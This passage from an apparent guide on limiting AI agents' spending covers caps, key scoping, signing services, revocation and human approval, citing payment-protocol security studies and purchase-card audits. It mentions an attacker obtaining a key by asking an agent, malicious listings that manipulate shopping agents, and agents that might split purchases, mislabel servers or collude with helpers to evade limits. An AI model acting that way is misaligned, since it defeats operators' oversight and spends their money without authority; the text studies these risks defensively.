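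A cap on hours doesn't limit how fast the agent can use them. With 200 processor-hours, it could run one processor for more than eight days or 200 processors for one hour. If the operator is worried about what could happen overnight, a limit on the number of machines is better. If those machines have at most eight processors in total, the agent can use no more than 96 processor-hours in 12 hours, whatever the price. Machine size needs a limit too, because a rule that only counted machines would still have let the DN42 agent rent servers with 48 virtual processors each.

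When a service is free or nearly free, the number of accounts needs its own cap, because no dollar limit will stop an agent from opening 60 free accounts. Requiring a person to create every account will prevent this.

A limit on quantity alone can let an agent overspend when prices rise. If the price of a processor doubles from $3 to $6 an hour, 200 hours cost $1,200 instead of $600. The operator should therefore set both limits, $600 and 200 hours, and stop the agent when it reaches either one.

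### What small payments can add up to

Cloudflare Wallets, announced in summer 2026, clearly illustrates what people can and can't specify with ordinary caps. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a main wallet for a person and separate "virtual wallets" for agents, which hold stablecoins and pay through x402. At the time of the announcement, customers could only reserve a name, and funding and payments were to come later.

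The owner can give each virtual wallet an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. Fortune (2026) describes these safeguards as optional. They suit Papper's purpose of letting an agent try many paid services for a few cents each. An agent with $10 can test plenty of them, and the owner risks much less than if it held $1,000.

A cap on each payment barely limits total spending on its own, because the agent can make any number of payments. An allowance limits the total for each period, but not what the agent still has when the period ends.

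Suppose the research agent has a weekly budget of $10, a maximum payment of $5 and a list of approved sellers that includes a company renting small servers for $5 a month. Each week it rents another server and spends the other $5 on data. After four weeks it has four servers running and has spent $40, all with approved sellers and never more than $5 in one payment. If the operator wanted the agent to have at most one server, none of the three controls would have enforced that limit.

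InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* similarly criticizes each control for comparing only the current payment with a fixed limit, when companies often want rules that connect payments, such as not paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour. The article also points out that simultaneous payments might all be approved because none of them has reduced the allowance yet. Cloudflare hasn't published how its allowance handles this.

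InfoQ finds the same gap among other providers, so for now the operator has to fill it. The simplest way is to keep a list of what the agent has, including servers, subscriptions and accounts, and check each purchase against it. The check could block the purchase of a second server even if it cost only a cent.

Wallet owners can also weaken their own limits. Papper describes a manual override, in which a person raises the limit or adds money once. This helps when the agent has a good reason to spend more, but every override adds to L in the exposure formula. If the weekly cap is $10, an owner who approves an extra $10 every week has in effect raised it to $20.

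### When a cap stops useful work

An effective cap will sometimes interrupt an agent's useful work, and this can be expensive. The AWS spend limit, for example, has optional controls that act several days before a project is due to reach the limit. The strictest of them shuts down the resources that cost the most. It terminates rented machines after copying their disks, and it deletes any custom model that the customer runs on reserved capacity, so the customer has to train the model again. When a project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and keeps the data, but permanently deletes the data if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

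Websites can also break when they reach a usage limit. *Cloudflare Spend Limits for a Workers Fleet* (Dubey, 2026) describes five sites whose image requests started failing in October 2026, when their shared free allowance for processing images ran out. Cloudflare has since introduced a spending limit that can pause some of its products. Dubey plans to use alerts first, with one high hard limit in case a program runs out of control.

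Willison would make hard caps the default and have customers tick a box to remove them. Willison expects most people and businesses would rather get errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is probably true of a bill that large, but it doesn't show whether a research agent should stop at $600 when it needs $610 to finish.

Whether a hard cap is worth having depends mostly on how much work a stop destroys. Suppose each job uses $300 of processor time, and the cap wrongly stops one job in 20, on average halfway through. If the agent saves nothing as it goes, each wrongful stop wastes $150, an average of $7.50 per job. Suppose also that without the cap, one job in 100 would go wrong and waste $1,200 before anyone responded to an alert. That averages $12 per job, so the cap is worth having. If only one job in 200 went wrong, the average would be $6, and the cap would cost more than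 it saved.

Saving work regularly makes a wrongful stop much less expensive. If the agent saves its progress every ten processor-hours, a wrongful stop wastes about $15 on average, or 75 cents when averaged over all jobs. The cap then pays for itself even if only one job in 1,600 would have gone wrong without it. An operator should therefore arrange for the agent to save its work before fine-tuning the cap.

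Warning the agent before it reaches the cap also helps. At 80% of the budget, the operator's software could tell the agent to save its work, start no new tasks and ask for more money if it needs it. The hard stop stays at 100% in case the agent ignores the message. Cloudflare's gateway can switch to a cheaper model when the budget for the expensive one runs out, so the work continues at lower quality. The cheaper model needs its own cap.

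### Testing whether a cap holds

Trying to exceed a cap is the only reliable way to find out whether it works. The operator should do this in a test account with the same settings as the real one, a low cap and a payment card with a low limit. Before the test, the operator should calculate the exposure to compare it with the bill.

Several copies of a simple script should then spend at once, as fast as the agent could, and keep trying after the service refuses. They should run through a reset of the cap, so a test of a monthly cap should start on the last day of the month. If the agent can rent machines, one should already be running when the account reaches the cap, because some caps block new purchases but leave existing machines on. The operator should also try to raise the cap with the agent's credentials.

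The final bill may take more than a day to arrive. The cap holds if the service refused new requests, the machine stopped, the agent's credentials couldn't change anything and the bill is no higher than the calculated exposure. If the operator received an email and the script kept spending, the cap is only an alert. The operator should repeat the test whenever the provider changes its billing settings. A $20 test in June would probably have shown the Codex user that the $600 limit did not stop spending.

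## Limiting what each key can buy, and revoking it

Most services accept a key from whoever sends it, so the Codex agent could run up charges with a key meant for another program. Operators can reduce the damage from a misused key through key scoping, which limits what the key can buy, from whom, up to what amount and until when. They also need a way to revoke a key quickly.

### The key stolen from METR

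In March 2026, an attacker stole a key from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal rented server that was meant to require a login. A fault in the AI-written software silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking an agent for it.

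The attacker used the key for three weeks, and the usage was worth about $600,000. The AI company had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that money, but the attacker still got the computing.

METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to spurious errors about usage limits. It also wasn't paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural ceiling. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key.

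A $500 daily cap on the key would have limited the attacker to $10,500 over 21 days, less than 2% of the actual amount. At the theft's average rate of about $1,190 an hour, the key would have stopped working after about 25 minutes each day. A cap that low might have blocked METR's own large evaluations if they used the same key, but one researcher's agents presumably needed far less than the whole organisation.

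### Five limits for a key

An operator should set five limits on each key. The table applies them to the key with which the research agent buys data.

| Limit | Setting for the data key | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent and one task | Only the research agent, for its current study | Revoking the key stops other agents' work too |
| Sellers | Only the data company | A thief can rent processors with it |
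| Amount | $20 a day and $200 in total | One bad night uses up the whole deposit |
| Expiry | The end of the study, two weeks away | A forgotten key keeps working |
| No further keys | Can buy data, but can't create keys or change limits | A thief makes a second key that outlives the first |

The list of sellers also protects an agent from its own poor choices. Li and colleagues imitated a directory of x402 sellers and added a seller with a description written to appeal to AI models. Across 12 kinds of service, three models chose that seller about 70% of the time. Newer models may choose better, but an agent whose key works with only two sellers can't pay a third, however attractive its description.

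An expiry date limits the damage from a theft that nobody notices. If METR's key had expired a week after the theft, the attacker's usage would have come to about $200,000 at the average rate. METR says it has since made its credentials expire sooner.

The ban on creating keys matters most after a theft. METR's attacker also added their own login key to the server, so cancelling only the stolen key would have left them with access. METR stopped the server and replaced every credential on it.

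### Keeping the key away from the agent

An agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have, so it is safer to keep the key in a separate service and let the agent only request payments.

Fireblocks, a company that holds cryptocurrency keys for businesses, documents this design for x402. The research agent receives a seller's quote and asks Fireblocks to sign the payment. Fireblocks checks the request against the operator's rules, such as a maximum per payment, a maximum per hour or day, and a list of permitted recipients. For a large payment, it can also ask a person to approve it on their phone. If the payment passes, Fireblocks signs it and the agent sends the signed authorisation to the seller.

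The agent software has no built-in spending cap, and the documentation tells customers to rely on Fireblocks' rules instead. Those rules still apply if someone takes over the computer running the agent. Fireblocks also advises customers to require two people to approve any change to the rules, and to give each agent its own account.

The agent still needs a credential to use Fireblocks, but a thief who stole it could request only payments that the rules allow. If the rules permit $10 a day to two known sellers, the thief could spend only $10 a day with those sellers. A thief with the wallet's own key could take the whole balance at once. Fireblocks is describing its own product, so an operator should check that the product refuses forbidden payments, as they would test a spending cap.

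The same arrangement works for an ordinary data or model key. The agent sends its request to a small gateway program, which checks the limits, adds the key and passes the request on. The gateway has to run somewhere the agent can't read its files. The gateway also helps when a seller offers only one unrestricted key per account, because it can apply the five limits.

### What the user authorised and what the wallet signs

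A separate signing service doesn't guarantee that a payment matches what the user wanted. A mandate may name the seller, the order, the price and the deadline, but a stablecoin's program on the blockchain checks only the fields in the wallet's signature, and there is no card issuer to check the rest.

You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call the difference the "authority gap". They define it by comparing two sets of possible outcomes:

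**Authority gap = outcomes the signature makes possible − outcomes the mandate allows**

If the gap is empty, nobody who gets hold of the signature can do anything the user didn't authorise.

They compared 12 methods of authorising a stablecoin payment, using local copies of programs that run on the Base blockchain. For each method they generated 300 mandates and tried up to nine kinds of violation, such as paying a different recipient or paying late. All 31,800 trials came out as they had predicted from the rules. The table shows the results for six kinds of violation and four of the methods. An allowance is permission for someone else to withdraw money from the wallet later.

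| Does the blockchain enforce the mandate's... | x402's usual payment | Allowance for the exact amount | Unlimited allowance | *Mandatelock* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipient? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| maximum per payment? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| total? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| deadline? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| choice of who submits the payment? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| order? | No | No | No | Yes |

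x402's usual payment does fairly well here. Someone who copies it can't redirect the money or take more of it. They can submit it before the intended facilitator does, hold it back until later, or present it as payment for another order at the same price. Of 26,653 payment authorisations sampled on Base between May and November 2026, 98.7% were of a kind that anyone holding the signature could submit. This measures exposure, and You and colleagues did not observe any actual misuse.

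An unlimited allowance is far more dangerous. In all 300 trials, the party holding it could still withdraw more money 30 days after the mandate expired. An operator should configure the signing service to reject unlimited allowances.

You et al. propose a fix called *Mandatelock*. The wallet puts a hash, a short fingerprint of the mandate's terms, into the field that normally holds a random number. A separate program on the blockchain receives the payment, checks the terms and forwards the money to the seller. Mandatelock rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests and added about $0.00018 to the cost of a payment. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol, a system for online shops, already prevents all nine violations, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample.

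The repair makes it harder for operators to restrict sellers by address. The wallet now signs a payment to the forwarding program, so every seller appears to have the same address. The signing service has to read the mandate to identify who will get the money.

### Checks missing from x402

Two other analyses examine what x402 sellers deliver in return for payment. Li and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated and test blockchains, and examined three software kits and four live test services. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their own accounts to test Coinbase's official kits and a working AI service from Thirdweb.

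Both teams found that sellers' software often failed to check which product a payment was for. None of Coinbase's four official kits checked this properly. Ling and colleagues used a payment for one item to get another item with the same price in all 100 attempts. Of 868 hosts in Coinbase's public directory, 38% offered several items at the same price, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable.

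Many sellers also did not reliably check whether a payment had already been used. Li and colleagues sent the same payment of a tenth of a cent to a live test service 1,000 times at once. The service answered 248 of the requests, but the blockchain recorded only one payment.

Sellers lose the money in these cases, but the problem also matters to operators. A payment record may show one purchase when there were 248 deliveries, which would badly understate what an agent has acquired.

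A cap can fail in the same way. Thirdweb's service let a buyer authorize a maximum charge, then billed for the text after producing it. It checked that the buyer had some allowance left but did not reserve the money. With an allowance of one cent, 50 simultaneous requests returned 4.7 cents' worth of text, and the service collected only about a tenth of a cent.

Ling and colleagues also prove that some prices can't reflect the computing a buyer uses. Many AI models produce hidden "thinking" text before their visible answer, and a seller may charge only for the answer. If the same answer costs the seller 1 cent to produce for one customer and 9 cents for another, the best compromise is to charge both 3 cents, which is three times the first customer's cost and a third of the second's. Any other price would be off by a larger factor for one of them. This is another reason to cap tokens or processor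 time as well as dollars.

Most of the other faults have fairly simple fixes. Ling and colleagues would include a hash of the full web request in the signature, so that a payment works for only one product. For charges that depend on use, they suggest setting aside the maximum first and refunding the unused part. Both teams want the software to mark a payment as in use before the seller delivers anything. Li and colleagues would let only the facilitator named by the payer submit a payment, because they found that an outsider who submitted it first could leave the buyer charged but without the goods.

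Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported theirs to Coinbase. In March 2026 the x402 project partly fixed the problem of repeated use on the Solana blockchain, where the software now remembers payments in progress for two minutes. Ling and colleagues don't describe this change as a response to their report.

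### Checks missing from AP2

AP2 already ties each payment to a particular order, because its final mandates contain a hash of the order that the seller signed. Its main weakness comes earlier, when the agent assembles the mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2 protects a mandate after signing, but not the product listings, messages and tool results that shaped it.

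A study of AP2's second version, which Google released in April 2026, listed 48 threats. Eight of these had a high severity score in at least one type of set-up. The researchers demonstrated all eight on a system they had built, since no complete public AP2 system existed. The scores are fairly reproducible, as eight independent raters arrived at the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, but they don't show how often such attacks will happen.

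In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for no more than $50 but approves a mandate for up to $80 that names no seller. The agent then pays $80. Every signature is valid, but nothing checks the mandate against the user's original request. Aviv and colleagues recommend doing this check with a fixed rule outside the language model. They also want the approval screen to show the exact maximum and warn the user when the mandate allows any seller.

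The other demonstrations involved more ordinary security failures:

| Missing check | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Which party is calling a shared tool, and which server is answering | Sign each call and tie each tool to one server |
| Which customer of a payment platform owns a stored credential | Label each credential with its owner and refuse everyone else |
| Whether both sides are using the current version of AP2 | Require an exact match, and stop if there isn't one |
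| Who supplied the information used to judge fraud risk | Accept it only with a signature from an approved source |

Aviv and colleagues also summarise *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and colleagues' earlier study of AP2's first version. In that study, malicious text changed how a shopping agent ranked products and made it leak user data, even though the mandates were signed. Again, nothing checked what the agent read before signing. Google's second version of AP2 fixed some of the problems researchers had found in the first and added defences against reusing a mandate.

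*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that covers x402, MPP, AP2 and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout system from OpenAI and Stripe. It uses Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol can never break a given rule or a sequence of events that breaks it. One such rule is that a buyer receives a service only after a payment for that same service.

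Jiang and colleagues' 86 tests reproduced 46 cases that were already known or served as calibration, and found 40 new inconsistencies. The common fault was a missing link between stages, such as between what the user authorised and what the seller delivered. In each case, they added the missing link to their model of the protocol and confirmed that the rule then held. They checked ten representative findings more concretely, some with working code. They reported the problems to the protocols' developers, who were still investigating or fixing several when the paper appeared.

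Aviv and colleagues warn that proofs of this kind can miss failures if they cover only the signed documents. Jiang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the agent may choose the wrong service or change the terms. But no proof about a protocol can show that a mandate matches what the user meant.

### When an agent delegates to other agents

The research agent might divide its work among helper agents, each of which needs to buy data. A helper should never have more authority than the agent that created it. It should have the same sellers or fewer, an expiry date that is no later, and an amount that comes out of its creator's remaining budget. If the agent has B dollars left and gives its helpers b₁, b₂ and so on, the rule for the amounts is:

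**b₁ + b₂ + ... ≤ B**

Suppose the agent has $140 left for data. It can give three helpers $40 each and keep $20. If the software instead copies the agent's $140 limit to every helper, the four agents can spend $560 in total. If each helper then creates two more with the same limit, and each of those creates another two, the resulting 22 agents can spend $3,080.

The agent shouldn't create its helpers' keys itself, but it can ask the signing service for them. For each key, the service can deduct the amount from the agent's own spending limit, copy the agent's other limits to the new key and record which agent asked. The operator can then revoke an agent's key and all its helpers' keys together.

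The amount agents can spend can also grow without anyone copying a limit. When an AP2 user approves conditions in advance, the agent signs each purchase with its own key. If several agents use the same approval at once, they can overspend unless whoever checks their purchases keeps one running total. AP2 reduces this risk by naming the agent's public key in the approval, so a helper can't use the approval unless the agent shares its signing key.

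Missing information is another cause. The camera mandate named no seller, and the system treated the blank as permission to pay anyone. When an agent passes a task to a helper, a blank list of sellers should mean the helper can't buy anything yet.

Helpers can also work together to do what none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one that can't raise its own limit might ask another that manages the settings to raise it. To prevent this, the signing service should check each request against the limits of the agent that first made it.

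Marketplaces cause a similar problem outside the operator's own system. Aviv and colleagues note that a mandate may name only the marketplace, while a seller on the marketplace sets the terms and supplies the goods. An operator who puts a marketplace on the list has probably approved every seller on it.

### Who can revoke a key, and what continues afterwards

Revoking a key stops new purchases with it, but earlier ones may continue to cost money.

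| What the operator wants to revoke | Who can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A key to a seller's service | The operator or the seller | Machines the agent has already rented |
| A virtual card | The operator or the issuer | Purchases the issuer has already approved |
| An agent's access to a signing service | The operator or the service | Payments the service has already signed |
| An allowance from a wallet | Whoever controls the wallet | Withdrawals that reach the blockchain first |
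| A wallet's own private key | Nobody, for a simple wallet with one key | Everything, until the operator moves the money |

A signed x402 payment stays valid until it expires. In the sample studied by You and colleagues, the median payment still had 296 seconds left when it settled, so someone could have held it back for almost five more minutes. About 0.6% had more than 30 days left. The payer can cancel a signed payment on the blockchain, but only if the cancellation arrives before the payment does. The payer can also make the payment fail by moving the money out of the wallet.

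This risk is small for the research agent. If it signs a one-cent payment every second and someone holds back the last 296 payments, the operator could lose another $2.96 after stopping the agent. A single $500 payment that stays valid for a month would be much more serious, so the signing service should refuse to sign payments with long expiry times.

### The cost of a slow response

Once the operator has noticed a problem, the further loss is easy to estimate:

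**Loss after detection = spending rate × time to stop**

This uses the rate and delay from the exposure formula, with the delay measured from when someone notices the problem. The time to stop includes finding the right key, reaching a person who can revoke it and waiting for the revocation to take effect. Signed payments that are still valid add to the loss, while an empty balance or a spending cap can stop it earlier.

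At the METR attacker's average rate, each extra hour would have used another $1,190 of credits. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a faster theft, from a company of three developers in Mexico. The thief ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days, or roughly $1,700 an hour, and so spent the company's usual monthly amount about every six minutes.

Nearly all of METR's loss came before the theft was detected. METR says it revoked the researcher's access immediately after tracing the theft, but by then the attacker had been using the key for weeks. An alert set at $1,000 a day would have gone off in under an hour at the average rate of spending. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and it monitors keys for unusual use.

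Suppose the research agent develops a fault at 4 a.m. and an alert goes out immediately, but the operator doesn't read it and revoke the keys until 8 a.m. Eight processors that together cost $24 an hour would cost $96 over those four hours. Buying one record a second would cost another $144, but the data key's $20 daily cap stops those purchases after 33 minutes. Revoking the keys automatically within five minutes would reduce the processor cost to $2, if it also shut down the machines.

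### Rehearsing a revocation

An operator can measure how long it takes to stop an agent by rehearsing with a test agent that has a few dollars to spend. The test agent should have a helper, a running machine and a signed payment that nobody has submitted yet. A colleague who didn't set up the system should receive the alert at an inconvenient hour and work only from the written instructions.

After the revocation, a script should try the old key and the helper's key, and submit the signed payment. Someone should also check whether the machine is still running. The time to stop runs from the alert until nothing is costing money. If that was 40 minutes and the real agent can spend $60 an hour, the loss after detection would be $40. An operator who finds that too much can lower the caps or automate the revocation.

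The rehearsal should include restarting the agent with a new key, so that the operator knows how long it takes. People hesitate to revoke a key if doing so stops a whole company's agents. Restoring access too soon is also a risk, so the operator should find out how the old key leaked before giving the agent a new one. During a separate attack in May 2026, METR took a faulty service offline and put it back a few days later without having noticed the fault, though the attackers didn't return to it.

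## Deciding which purchases a person must approve

Revoking a key limits the damage after a bad purchase, while requiring a person's approval can prevent the purchase. But approval takes time, and people who get too many requests stop reading them, so the operator has to choose which purchases need approval.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review saves money when:

**chance that the purchase is bad × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review**

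At $60 an hour, a one-minute review by the operator costs $1. Suppose one purchase in 500 is bad and the operator catches 80% of the bad ones. The review is then worthwhile if refusing a bad purchase avoids a loss of more than $625, because 1 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8) = 625. If habit lowers the catch rate to 20%, the loss has to be more than $2,500.

The research agent's whole monthly budget is $600, so on these figures none of its purchases would be worth a minute's review if the operator could lose only the price. A ten-second check costs 17 cents and is worthwhile for purchases above about $104. Bad purchases may be more common than one in 500 when an agent is new. If one in 50 is bad, a one-minute review costing $1 is worthwhile for purchases above $62.50.

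Waiting for an operator's approval can cost much more than the time the operator spends reading the request. If eight rented processors sit idle for half an hour until the operator answers, the review costs $13 instead of $1. The agent should therefore ask before it rents the machines, and do other work while it waits.

### How people respond to repeated requests

The best recent evidence on catch rates comes from Claude Code, which long asked users by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

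Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't show much by itself, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. Anthropic also ran a more informative experiment, in which it paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

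If one purchase in 500 is bad and reviewers catch 13.6% of the bad ones, a $1 review is worth its cost only for purchases above about $3,700. If reviewers catch only 5%, that threshold rises to $10,000.

Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also approving commands rather than purchases, in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. An operator spending its own money would probably do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so they don't explain why the testers got worse as it went on.

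A few careful reviews are better than many quick ones, though even careless approval can save money. A two-second click costs about 3 cents, and if it catches 5% of bad purchases, it saves money when a bad purchase would lose more than $333. When a bad purchase would lose $5,000, the click avoids 50 cents of expected loss, while a careful review that costs $1 and catches 80% of bad purchases avoids $8.

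People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans. Some of that difference must come from people's preferences rather than closer attention, since a plan gives them more to disagree with. The difference is still a reason for the research agent to submit a week's purchases as one plan instead of asking about each one.

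Many people eventually turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had ever skipped permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to jc-aiwiki, a collection of notes on AI research, an earlier Anthropic study found that automatic approval rises from 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% by 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some of this rise may come from users changing the settings to give it more independence as they get to know it. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

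An operator can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad purchases by copying Anthropic's experiment. The signing service occasionally sends the reviewer a fake request for an obviously bad purchase, and never pays it, even if the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves three out of five fake requests, the operator should send reviewers fewer requests before relying on their approval for anything important.

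### Why price is a poor guide to importance

Most approval settings use a price threshold because software can easily compare two numbers. But whether a purchase should be reviewed depends on the loss that review would prevent, which can be far more than the price.

Suppose the research agent wants to buy $500 of data from its usual supplier and open a new server account for $5 a month. If the data is useless, the operator loses $500. The server can keep running after the study ends, store copies of the agent's files and run programs that nobody is monitoring, and anyone who breaks into it can take the keys stored there. Suppose a bad server account would cost $2,000 to clean up. A $1 review that catches 80% of bad purchases is then worthwhile if more than one such account in 1,600 is bad. For the data, the threshold is one in 400. If approval were required only above $50, a person would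 review the data purchase but not the server account.

### Four kinds of purchase that need approval

An operator can avoid this problem by requiring approval for certain kinds of purchase at any price. Four kinds matter most:

- **New accounts**, because they give the agent a relationship with a seller that it can use again.
- **Recurring commitments**, because the first payment is only a small part of the cost.
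- **Computing power**, because the agent can use it for almost anything, including running more agents.
- **Anything that outlives the task**, meaning that it will keep running, charging or giving access after the task ends.

The table applies this to the research agent.

| Purchase | Price | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record from the usual supplier | $0.01 | Agent | The operator has already approved the supplier and the deposit |
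| A record or two from an unfamiliar x402 seller | $0.02 | Agent | It needs no account, and the wallet holds only $10 |
| A new data deposit | $200 | Operator | It is a good time to check a sample of earlier calls |
| Ten processor-hours | $30 | Operator | It is computing power |
| A free trial of another data service | $0 | Operator | It opens an account and may later start charging |
| A small server | $5 a month | Operator | It belongs to all four kinds |

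The $600 budget covers one $200 deposit, 13 blocks of processor time and the $10 wallet. Reviewing each block for a minute would cost $13 in total. On money alone, a $1 review of a $30 block is worthwhile only if more than one block in 24 is a mistake, and that rate seems pessimistic. The operator would do better to approve three or four blocks at once, with a short explanation of what the agent will run on them.

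Approving several blocks at once also lets the agent work through nights and weekends without a new approval. On Friday afternoon, the operator could approve four blocks for a named job, limit the agent to eight processors at a time, and set the approval to expire on Monday morning. The agent could then use up to 40 processor-hours over the weekend. If the signing service also controls what the machines run, the agent can't use the approval for another job.

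The signing service should write the approval request, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably describe the purchase misleadingly. The service can take the seller and the price from the payment. It should also show the full commitment and how to end it. For the server, it should show "$60 a year until someone cancels" rather than "$5".

For *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, looked for 1,058 easily stolen items that agencies had bought, such as computers and cameras. The agencies couldn't account for 458 of them. GAO's selection wasn't random, and one group of Army servers made up most of the missing value. But GAO sensibly concluded that agencies should promptly record such items even when an employee buys them with a card meant for small purchases. The operator's list of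 an agent's servers and accounts serves the same purpose as these records.

### How government employees split purchases

Those cards are the largest test of relaxing an organisation's rules for purchases below a certain price. US federal employees have used them since the late 1980s. A 1994 reform let them make purchases of up to $2,500 without competitive bids if the price seemed reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. This limit, the micro-purchase threshold, later rose to $3,000 and, in 2017, to $10,000. A rule published in the Federal Register (2025) raised it to $15,000 from 1 October 2025. Purchases below the threshold don't need bids, but GAO still expects someone to approve them beforehand or review them later.

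A threshold gives people a reason to split a large purchase into small ones. GAO (2002) found that Army employees made many purchases of similar items to get around the $2,500 limit. GAO also found that the Air Force had weak controls against this practice.

In one case, an employee of the Department of Agriculture bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques from a purchase card account, two for $25,000 and one for $7,811, because each cheque had a printed limit of $25,000. The employee admitted breaking the department's rules for buying vehicles and called them too cumbersome. The car went to the overseas office that had asked for it. If small payments go through at once and larger ones have to wait for a person, an agent could split purchases simply to avoid the delay.

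It's hard to tell how common splitting is. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reports that investigators at one Veterans Affairs hospital found 37 split purchases in a sample of 130. But they were following up allegations, so that rate may not be typical. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found one split purchase in a random sample of 300, drawn from more than 17 million small purchases across the government. Auditors also examined seven others that looked like splits, and all were legitimate. In one case, an employee had paid the same company twice on the same day for repairs to different homes.

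Those seven are a reason to be careful with automated counts. FEDweek reports that Veterans Affairs auditors matched payment records and found about 226,000 potential split purchases, worth more than $560 million. Some were probably as legitimate as the home repairs, and investigating each one takes a person's time.

### Whether the approving officials caught anything

The officials who approved card spending often missed obvious problems. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2002) reports that at the worst Air Force locations, up to 89% of the approvals GAO tested were routine, made without comparing the card statement with what the purchases were for. A postmaster used a government card for online dating subscriptions over 15 months. These were the only charges on the card, and the Postal Service authorised every one. The number of purchases on that card can't have tired the reviewer, so giving reviewers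 fewer requests doesn't guarantee that they will read them.

Approval can also cost more than it saves. The Department of the Interior let cardholders make most small purchases without documenting a request or prior approval. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* recommended requiring both for purchases that cardholders initiated themselves, but the department replied that this would cost more than it saved.

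Small purchases across the government averaged about $468, and GAO estimated that 2% of purchases were improper. If reviewers caught 80% of improper purchases and each one were a total loss, approval would be worthwhile under the review rule at a cost of up to about $7.50 per purchase. Most weren't total losses, so the real limit is lower. The five improper purchases in GAO's sample included a $2 charge approved by mistake and some uniform items that the wrong employee had bought. The Interior Department was therefore probably right about ordinary supplies, though its argument is weaker for computers.

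As a compromise, GAO suggested approving purchases in advance within broad but limited categories, an approach that also suits agents. One agency gave an employee a year's permission to buy engineering supplies, road crew supplies and simple services. The research agent's weekend processor plan is a smaller version of this.

### Limits on running totals

A rule that checks one payment at a time can't detect splitting, so the approval rule should use running totals:

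**spending in the last 30 days + new payment > threshold → ask a person**

The signing service should keep a running total of spending for each seller and each purpose. Suppose the operator must approve spending above $50 per seller or above $100 on datasets from outside the usual supplier. The research agent wants a $200 dataset and buys the first quarter of it for $50. Buying the second quarter would bring the seller's total to $100, so the operator must approve it. If the agent instead spends another $50 on data from a different outside seller, it reaches the $100 limit, and its next dataset purchase from any outside seller needs approval.

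The US Department of Transportation uses similar limits. A policy published by the Federal Highway Administration describes a monthly limit on each cardholder's total purchases and restrictions on the types of business where the card works, which are identified by the card networks' category codes.

Spending limits on individual buyers fail when several buyers work together. FEDweek describes a manager at the Department of Commerce who told five employees to split monthly telecommunications bills across their cards. An AI agent could split a purchase among five helper agents in the same way, so limits need to apply to the combined spending of all of an operator's agents.

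Purposes are harder to count than sellers, because somebody has to label each payment. If the agent writes the labels, it may describe a server as "data storage". The operator can instead assign a purpose to each approved seller, but this doesn't work well when a company sells both data and servers.

An agent can also stay below the thresholds by spreading out its purchases. Spending $50 with a seller every 30 days comes to about $600 a year without any request for approval. The operator could add an annual limit, but normal spending with a regular supplier would then reach it and cause needless requests. Giving each regular supplier its own threshold, based on what the agent should need, is better. The $5 server would fall below all of these limits, but it still needs approval because of the type of purchase.

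### Approval settings in Walmart's Agent Profiles

Shops are beginning to offer their own approval settings. In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement in detail. Each agent gets its own profile within the customer's account, and the customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart planned to launch the profiles by late November.

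Walmart's statement doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. Under a $100 limit per order, an agent could spend $2,700 in 30 days by placing a $90 order every day, but it could place only one such order under a $100 monthly limit.

The two options, as announced, don't distinguish between kinds of purchase. A customer who wants to approve only subscriptions would have to approve groceries too. This is a bigger problem for a company whose agents buy things all day than for a household whose agent shops once a week. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent released as a preview on the same day, makes online purchases with the user's approval.

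Walmart's profiles also make it easier to check purchases afterwards. Agents have been signing in with their customers' own credentials, so the agent's orders and the customer's appear in a single list. With profiles, the agent's purchases appear separately, and the customer can switch the agent off without changing their own password.

### Approval, random checks and delays compared

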